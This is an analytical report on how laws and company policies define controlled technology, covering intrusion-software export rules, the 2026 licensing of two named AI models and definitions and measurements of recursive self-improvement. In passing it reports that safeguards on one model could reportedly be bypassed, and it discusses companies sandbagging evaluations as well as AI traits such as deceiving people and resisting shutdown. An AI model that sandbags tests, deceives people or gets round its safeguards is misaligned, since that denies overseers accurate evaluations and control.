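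The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with exceptions only for some exports to or for the US government. Officials would have favoured sales to most American subsidiaries, to certain business partners in allied countries and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would have judged other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. By default, they would have refused any product that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Applicants might also have had to hand over source code.

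The bureau acknowledged that the proposal covered products for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. Such a test is more useful if it resembles a real attack, but the features that make it realistic could have triggered the presumption of refusal. US rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the country as an export, so an international research team might have needed licences to work together.

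The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments and, in a later rule, grouped the objections under three headings. Many commenters said the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. Many said licensing would burden legitimate security work, and many warned that the control on technology could cripple research. There was already some evidence that the wording could discourage legitimate activity. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the rules was difficult to comply with.

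Kevin Wolf, the official in charge of export administration, responded for the government that November in *Update 2015 Conference* (Wolf 2015). He said the Wassenaar rule was meant to be narrow and affect only a few companies, but the comments gave "clear evidence" of a dramatically greater impact. He promised not to implement the controls until officials had dealt with the reasonable concerns.

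Another surveillance control in the same package drew less criticism for being too broad. It covered systems that intercept and analyse internet traffic, but only if they performed every function on a list. Commenters later complained that the control was complicated, and the bureau expected it to cover few products.

### Exceptions for purpose and recipient

The United States went back to the other Wassenaar countries in 2016 and 2017 and negotiated three main changes, published in December 2017.

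- The entries for equipment and software now refer to "command and control", which describes a spyware operator's console more closely than "operation" or "communication" did.
- The control on technology for developing intrusion software excludes exchanges for vulnerability disclosure, meaning reports to those who can fix a flaw, or for responding to a cyber incident.
- The software entry excludes products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

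None of the three changes altered the definition of intrusion software. The first improved the technical description. Under the second, which had little to do with the technology itself, a researcher can now send details of an exploit to the company whose software it breaks without a licence, but may need one to send the same details to a spyware developer. The third exempted a type of product.

The United States finally adopted the controls in an interim rule in October 2021, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). ACE removes the licence requirement for most destinations. According to the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the version in force in August 2026 still withholds the exception in four situations, with some carve-outs:

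1. The item is going to a country under the strictest US controls, such as Iran or Cuba.
2. The customer is a government, or someone acting for one, in a wider group of countries of concern. In 2022 that group included Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, and Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) describes limited allowances for their authorities.
3. The customer is private but located in a country that raises national security concerns or is under an arms embargo. Banks, insurers, medical institutions and American subsidiaries can still receive most of the items, and vulnerability disclosure and incident response remain exempt.
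4. The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

The favoured customers are nearly the same as those who benefited when the government relaxed encryption controls in 1998. In both cases, the government wrote a technical description that covered much legitimate business, then identified the recipients it trusted.

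The fourth condition comes closest to separating a hired tester from a criminal with the same tool, because only the tester has permission. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) recognized that regulators prefer to judge technology by its intrinsic features because this spares them from judging intent, but argued that the approach fails for software. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons also depend on purpose. Under the US rule, the exporter must assess the purpose before the sale.

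Bratus and colleagues had proposed putting permission into the definition. They would have controlled "exfiltration software", which sends out data it did not create, and does so without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. Secretly sending out data is much closer to the harm that worried the drafters than breaking a program's defences is. But informed permission required telling people about every recipient of their data, and many phone apps collect a user's location without naming everyone who will get it. Bratus and colleagues believed the definition would not cover apps because phones ask users to approve access, but a strict regulator might have disagreed.

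For the new entries on intrusion tools, the bureau estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year would qualify for the ACE exception and about 50 would need a licence application. It had no direct data on these products, so it worked from broader trade figures. It put the total paperwork cost at $2,520 a year, which one commenter called a gross underestimate without offering another figure.

The bureau received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule, so the changes had probably satisfied many of the original critics. Some commenters said that the exemptions for disclosure and incident response were still too narrow, because researchers also share information that is not tied to a particular flaw or attack. Another warned that researchers would have to check whether foreign colleagues worked for a government before talking to them. The bureau agreed that this would sometimes be necessary, and said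 that governments of concern could otherwise obtain the tools through people acting on their behalf.

The bureau kept the control because the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or attacks that disrupt networks. The law firm Wiley, in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), quotes the Commerce Department as wanting to ensure that American companies "are not fueling authoritarian practices". In its final rule of May 2022, the bureau also added the condition about unauthorised use to the encryption exception, so that a hacking tool could not avoid that condition by qualifying as an encryption product.

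### Effects on the spyware trade

The controls gave European authorities some power over companies within their jurisdiction. Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, in 2016. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group over unlicensed sales of spyware to Turkey. Both actions would have been harder without a licensing requirement.

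There is little evidence that the controls shrank the overall trade. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or digital forensics technology from private companies between 2011 and 2023. Most had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but it applies similar control lists, and its defence ministry had approved exports by NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware. Licensing restrains sales only if officials are willing to refuse them, even when the product is well defined.

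Two weeks after publishing the 2021 rule, the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO and three other companies by name. Governments that have a definition are still working out how to use it. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, set out to clarify how export controls can apply to commercial intrusion tools, more than 12 years after the Wassenaar countries first agreed to control them.

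### Two AI models controlled by name

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models that could do the work of intrusion tools. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 12 letter to the AI developer Anthropic that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and write working exploits. Fable was a version of Mythos with added safeguards, but officials had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass them.

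Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

The letter named two products, so Anthropic knew what it covered, but other developers could not tell which abilities would bring them a similar letter. Mayer Brown, a law firm, suggests that the government could publish a general control once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. The firm also questions whether existing law covers access to a model over the internet, because earlier official opinions said that remote use of software was not an export.

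Security professionals raised the same objection as in 2015. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*, reported that more than 100 of them had signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed it. If other models were nearly as capable, a general definition based on this ability would have had to include them, even some that the signatories regularly used for security audits.

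President Trump's June 2 executive order on voluntary reviews had already called for benchmark tests to help identify "covered frontier models". The government had not yet published the definitions when HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) described the scheme around the end of June.

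## Defining recursive self-improvement in laws and company policies

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would restrict how AI companies do research, including work they never sell or publish. People use the term for things as different as a program that rewrites itself, a research department with no human staff, and an engineer using a very good coding assistant.

### From Good's machine to the coding assistant

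The British mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His condition is stricter than necessary, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing AI could start the same process.

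Other researchers took the "self" literally. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are very hard to find for realistic programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and their academic partners built in 2025, tests its changes instead. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, and its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The edits changed the code around the agent's language model but not the model itself. Whether the AI improved itself depends on whether "AI" means the model or the whole system, which a legal definition would have to specify.

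AI companies make most of their progress by training new models, so the system that does the research is usually not the one that improves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* analyses a process like this, in which AI takes over the research and progress speeds up through better model designs, training methods, data and supporting software. These gains could come especially fast because they don't require building new factories first.

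The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, an oversight project at the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, defines recursive self-improvement in two steps. An AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to be "meaningfully more capable", then uses the improved version to make further improvements. *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7*, from the campaign group Ban RSI, requires only one step: "AI doing the work of building more powerful AI".

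In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave the researchers they interviewed a much more demanding definition of an intelligence explosion. Under this definition, each AI develops a better one faster than its predecessor did, and past a certain point the process no longer needs people.

| Source | What improves | Must the gains feed back? | Can people still take part? |
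|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | The system's own architecture, training or code | Yes | Yes |
| Field and colleagues (intelligence explosion) | AI capabilities in general | Yes, faster each time | Yes, but eventually the process doesn't need them |
| Ban RSI | AI, by any route | No | Yes |

These differences determine when a ban would start to apply. Ban RSI's definition already covers much of what AI companies do, as the campaign accepts. Under the institute's definition, a regulator would have to wait until an improved system was making further improvements, after at least one round of self-improvement. If the regulator waited for an intelligence explosion as Field and colleagues define it, the process might already be sustaining itself.

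The Institute for Security and Technology expects RSI to arrive through gradual gains in models, their tools and the software that coordinates them, rather than in a single breakthrough. It reports no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Jackson wrote for the same project, discusses how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations is promising because an auditor can check whether an AI agent has permission to start a training run, or whether a person must approve the results, without having to determine how intelligent the agent is.

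### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their bill, now S. 5493, on September 3, 2026, and released the text on September 23. Under their early summary, an AI could count as superintelligent merely by matching human performance. The bill's definition is stricter. According to Stan, a system must either beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

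The difference between AI that matches people and AI that beats them already matters. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that reasons as well as people, so the early wording might have covered Astra.

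The introduced bill is also much broader than the early summary because it makes certain capabilities illegal in themselves. Under the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. According to Reason, the bill calls the illegal capabilities "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defines them as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Almost any improvement in reasoning could lead to superintelligence, so what the bill prohibits depends mostly on the list.

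The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Reason, the list also covers circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Some of these traits are very broad if taken literally. A program that bluffs well at poker deceives humans, and the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own functions although it is far from superintelligent.

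The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the bill, without a definition. The first precursor trait comes closest to defining it, but a developer applying that trait would have to settle several questions.

- "Capacity" refers to what a system can do, whatever its owner does with it. A company that used a model only to answer customers' questions would still break the law if the model could automate AI research.
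- "Automate" could mean part of the work or all of it. Software has chosen training settings automatically for years, so the first reading covers very ordinary tools. On the second reading, this half of the trait would not apply until AI could do the whole job.
- "Greatly accelerate" needs a baseline. The comparison could be with research done without any AI, or with the pace a year earlier. A company that sped up a little every year might never exceed the second baseline by much.
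- The ban applies to a system that "displays" a trait. An ability that nobody has tested for may go unnoticed, which gives developers the same reason not to look that Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about.

The prohibition also covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even internally. Covering internal use closes an important gap, because a company could otherwise use its best research model without releasing it. The ban on possession could affect anyone who has downloaded a capable open model.

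Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw existing AI. The best evidence for this objection comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in a press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, which are two of the listed traits. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

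The argument is convincing, though a court could read "automate" more narrowly than it is meant in a press release. The sponsors might also accept part of the conclusion, since they want to pause frontier development immediately. But a ban on possession would also end the use of existing models, which a pause on development would allow. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. If the first trait covers today's best general models, the bill would remove some of the tools that researchers might use to make those breakthroughs.

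Sanders bases his case for acting early on AI executives' statements about their own products. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that if those executives admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. He compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. On this view, a law that applied only once superintelligence appeared would come too late, so the law has to name earlier warning signs and accept some false positives. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

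In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would address only RSI, and thought it might attract some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill. A skinny bill would have to include the definition that the September bill lacks, because it would contain little besides the ban.

### Company thresholds

AI companies have written their own definitions of recursive self-improvement into their policies on dangerous capabilities. These policies set capability thresholds at which a company promises stronger precautions or a halt. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included thresholds for AI research. Some of these thresholds describe a job that AI can do, and others describe how fast AI progresses.

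| Policy | Threshold based on work | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | Two years of progress in one, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024 |
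| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same total cost | Substantially faster progress, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 |

The speed thresholds differ widely. Progress at three times the old rate would exceed Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's example but fall well short of OpenAI's. The companies also measure progress differently. Anthropic used effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in methods. It put the historical increase at about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would mean an increase of roughly 1,000-fold. OpenAI counted generations of models and gave the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example.

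OpenAI's Critical threshold is the closest of these to a prohibition. The company promised to halt further development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards and security. But the speed test would be met late, because it requires research to run at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". Three months at that pace would produce 15 months' worth of 2024 progress. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could be met sooner, but the framework doesn't say how to test for one.

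Both OpenAI thresholds are hard to measure. A company decides which releases count as a new "generation", and the amount of improvement between generations may vary widely. The High threshold compares today's researchers with the same researchers in 2024, and every year it becomes harder to find people who still work as they did then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's threshold is similar but uses the 2018–2024 average as its baseline, and progress may already have been faster than that average during METR's baseline period.

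The companies also judge their own results. OpenAI's staff assess a model and its leadership decides whether it has reached the threshold, even though a finding of "Critical" would stop the company's most valuable work. Outsiders cannot easily check a company's claims about how quickly its research is going. California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

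Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on December 4, 2026, would instead require independent safety tests before developers use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Independent testing would remove the conflict of interest in companies testing their own systems, but the testers would still need to know what counts as greatly accelerated research.

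### Human approval

Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 instead based their red line on human control. Field and colleagues quote it as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The full statement is stricter because it bars systems from being *able* to do this without explicit human approval and assistance, and it also covers the creation of new systems that are at least as capable.

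Under the short version, which forbids an act, a company could comply by recording who approved each change, and an inspector could read the record. The full version forbids an ability, so a company would have to show that its system could not improve itself. That is much harder, both for the reasons computability theory gives and because developers may not know everything a model can do.

Approval is a useful test only if the people giving it think about what they are approving. A director who signs off on a year of automated experiments has given explicit approval, and so has an engineer who clicks "accept" on hundreds of changes a day without reading them. A workable rule would have to specify how often people must approve changes and what they must understand first. Even then, it would permit very fast self-improvement as long as people kept approving it. The Beijing line protects human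 control, while the American bill also addresses speed.

### Drawing the line at today's models

The Ban RSI campaign's preferred rule would prohibit large AI companies from using models more powerful than today's to help with AI research, ideally under an international treaty. The campaign doesn't try to identify when AI research becomes recursive. Companies could still build stronger models, but their researchers would have to use existing tools. The campaign says this would let AI progress continue at its present pace without accelerating.

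This rule avoids most of the trouble with "automate" and "greatly accelerate" because it depends on which model a researcher used, not on how much the model helped. It also allows for the fact that AI already helps to build AI. But a law needs a specific date instead of "today", and Ban RSI doesn't specify whose models set the limit. One of its formulations refers to the models each company has now, which would let the leading company keep better research tools than its rivals. Another refers only to the AIs of today. If the strongest current model is unreleased, outsiders may not know what the limit is.

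The campaign suggests measuring power by "ECI and cost". ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores. It fixes the scale by setting one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and another, GPT-5, at 150.

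The index is useful to a lawmaker because it combines many tests, so nobody can evade the limit by doing badly on just one, and because it can compare models that took different tests. But it becomes much less precise when models score near the maximum on its benchmarks. If $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$ rises from 0.5 to 2.5, the expected score rises from 62 to 92 percent. An equal increase, from 5 to 7, raises the score only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks, but each addition may shift the estimates for older models, including the one that marks the legal limit. A law could freeze the index on a certain date, but new models would soon reach the top of the frozen benchmarks.

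General capability is also an imperfect proxy for skill at AI research. A company could train a specialised model that was excellent at designing training runs but mediocre at law, medicine and history, and the model's overall index might stay below the threshold. The campaign recognises that companies might also "sandbag", or deliberately make their models perform badly on the tests, and it makes its proposal conditional on their not doing so.

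Including cost in the measure is sensible, but Ban RSI doesn't specify which cost it means. Running costs matter a great deal because a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to run, so the same budget could soon run many more copies of a model as capable as today's. A company that did this might speed up its research considerably without using a more capable model. A limit on capability alone would not prevent that, so the campaign's promise of a steady pace depends on defining cost correctly.

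#### The exemption for safety work

The campaign would let researchers use stronger models to monitor AI and make it safer, "in ways that clearly don't make it more powerful". This resembles the exemption for reporting software flaws in the rules on intrusion tools, and has the same dual-use problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as safety research. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. The technique made models better behaved and much more useful, and helped make ChatGPT possible.

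The word "clearly" would probably exclude work like that from the exemption. This favours caution, because doubtful projects are forbidden. But many of the most valuable safety methods are doubtful by this standard, since a model that follows its instructions more reliably is also more capable in practice. A regulator might do better to approve projects one at a time than to rely on a general exemption, though this would leave much of the definition to later judgment.

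#### Safeguards against a company's own staff

The campaign says one way to enforce the ban is to build safeguards into stronger models so that they refuse to help with AI research, as current models refuse to help with hacking. The safeguards would also apply inside the company, and testers would try to defeat them. If the safeguards held, a regulator would have some evidence it could check without watching every researcher.

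The comparison with hacking has limits. Hackers are usually outsiders whom the company wants to stop. With AI research, the safeguard restricts employees of the company that controls it, and the company would profit if the safeguard failed. Besides testing one version of a model, a regulator would therefore need assurance that the company used the same protected version internally.

Forbidden requests may also be harder to recognise. A request to write malicious code often has a visible target, but much of AI research is ordinary programming, statistics and debugging. Blocking all of that would make the model nearly useless for software work, one of its main commercial uses. Blocking only obvious requests, such as one to design a new training algorithm, would still allow a lot of the engineering that speeds up research.

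### What AI researchers make of red lines

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about red lines, having invited 182. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crosses it. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

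Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to deal with it, and even supporters saw problems. Almost all favoured making companies' work more transparent.

The central difficulty was what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. A phrase such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger fairly well, but nobody knows how to measure it. A score on a named benchmark is easy to measure, but a model can reach it without becoming dangerous, or become dangerous without reaching it. As one forecasting researcher put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. The proposals for banning RSI have this problem. The bill's first trait describes the danger closely but is very hard to apply, while Ban RSI's index gives a number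 that may have little to do with research ability.

The trade-off between precision and relevance is probably less strict than the forecaster implied. A badly chosen number can be both imprecise and irrelevant, as some of the computer export thresholds were, so there is room to improve a definition on both counts. In the interviews, fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. A definition could treat these separately, for example by including a criterion based on who chooses which experiments to run. Participants also suggested milestones such as a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, or AI that can work alone on a 40-hour project.

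Participants also worried about timing. One researcher said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless. Another expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. A participant who had left a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair description of a rule that any outsider can check and that executives can't reinterpret.

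The study shows how some well-placed researchers think, but not how common their views are. Most of those invited did not take part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks or recommendations. A single author developed the categories for analysing the transcripts, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, including the one on red lines. The interviews took place before the main 2026 proposals, so nobody was responding to the actual wording of a ban.

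Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked. They suggested measures such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated AI research and more information about models that companies use only internally. Internal use matters because half of the 20 participants who took a clear position expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while only a fifth expected a public release. Reporting rules still need a definition of automated research, but a mistake in that definition does less harm than one in a ban.

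## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

AI already does some of the research at every leading AI company, so a rule against automated research needs a scale for measuring automation and a threshold on that scale. Companies and outside evaluators have tried four scales: how much of the code AI writes, how many research tasks it leads, how long a task it can finish, and how much faster models are improving. Figures for Anthropic range from a doubling to a 45-fold increase, depending on the scale.

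### Code written by AI

The simplest measure is the share of new code that AI wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted lines merged into production and attributed to Claude. It considers the figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and because people did not write all the remaining lines. In September the share was over 90 percent, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's October securities filing.

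AI's share of the work doesn't show whether the work went faster. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day now writes 20 and leaves 80 to an AI. Another still writes 100 and has an AI add 400. AI's share is 80 percent in both cases, but only the second engineer produces more code.

Counting code per engineer avoids that problem but creates another, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, an increase the company called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In the October filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Even if the company calculated the two figures somewhat differently, it is hard to believe that its research sped up more than fivefold in one quarter.

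Researchers disagree about how to estimate productivity from such numbers. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that AI that wrote 90 percent of engineers' code would make them less than twice as productive. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line was as good and as concise as before, the eightfold increase implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him.

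### Research tasks that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure that covers research as well as code. The measure uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads" a task, meaning it completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results.

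*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic made this measurement. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude instance assigned each a level of AI involvement. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but no measured task was fully autonomous.

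The underlying change may have been more gradual than the jump from 1 to 26 percent. If AI's part in many tasks grew steadily from just under the definition of "leads" to just over it, the share would jump even though no single task had changed much. The result also depends on how the company divides up its work. If AI leads one task in four, the share is 25 percent, but recording that task as three smaller ones raises it to three in six, or 50 percent. One of the company's own models also did the grading, so a regulator would need to check a sample by hand before accepting the result.

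A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raises a different objection, that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. For example, Anthropic reports that in April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have assigned a person to it, so counting it raises AI's share even though it replaced no human research.

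### Length of task

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do rather than how a company uses it. Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours.

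Anthropic reports horizons of about 4 minutes for its best model in March 2024, 90 minutes a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. It says the general trend has sped up from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. But its three examples show about 4.5 doublings in the first year and 3 in the second, so the apparent trend depends heavily on the models chosen.

The test is also running out of hard tasks. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested 40 hours as a milestone. A law that set its limit there would need new tasks, and timing each one would take a paid expert a week.

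### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can be surveyed about whether AI is speeding up their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and considered its results weak evidence because of the small sample, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

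METR then tried to measure progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

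The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which the company's scores had risen in two periods:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year, March 2024 to October 2025}}.$$

| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
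| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The analysis included models that Anthropic had never released. METR could place them on the timeline by the day each became available to most employees, according to Brinsa's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Including them made a difference because with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

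METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though it thinks other factors influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

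The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The largest difficulty for outsiders is that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it to withhold material that could help competitors. The omissions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), they also include the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

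#### Rival explanations

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}.$$

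He finds that AI's share falls below half when he allows for growth in experiment compute. METR's exclusion of training compute doesn't settle the issue, because the compute used for final training runs and for experiments can grow at different rates.

The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models show one similar doubling about a year later, so they may have gained the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. Epoch AI's data support the first part of this argument, since the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's lower estimate for all developers together also fits, though METR mentions other possible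 reasons for it, such as an understatement of Anthropic's earlier scores. Choosing between these explanations would probably require the redacted evidence.

If METR is right about the cause, researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding methods takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas are found first. A rule that said "doubles the pace of AI research" without specifying models, methods or researchers could therefore be read in ways that differ by a factor of five.

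#### A threshold of two

Anthropic's policy shows how awkward such a number is in practice. According to Cotra's summary, the July 2026 version sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version of this statement, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

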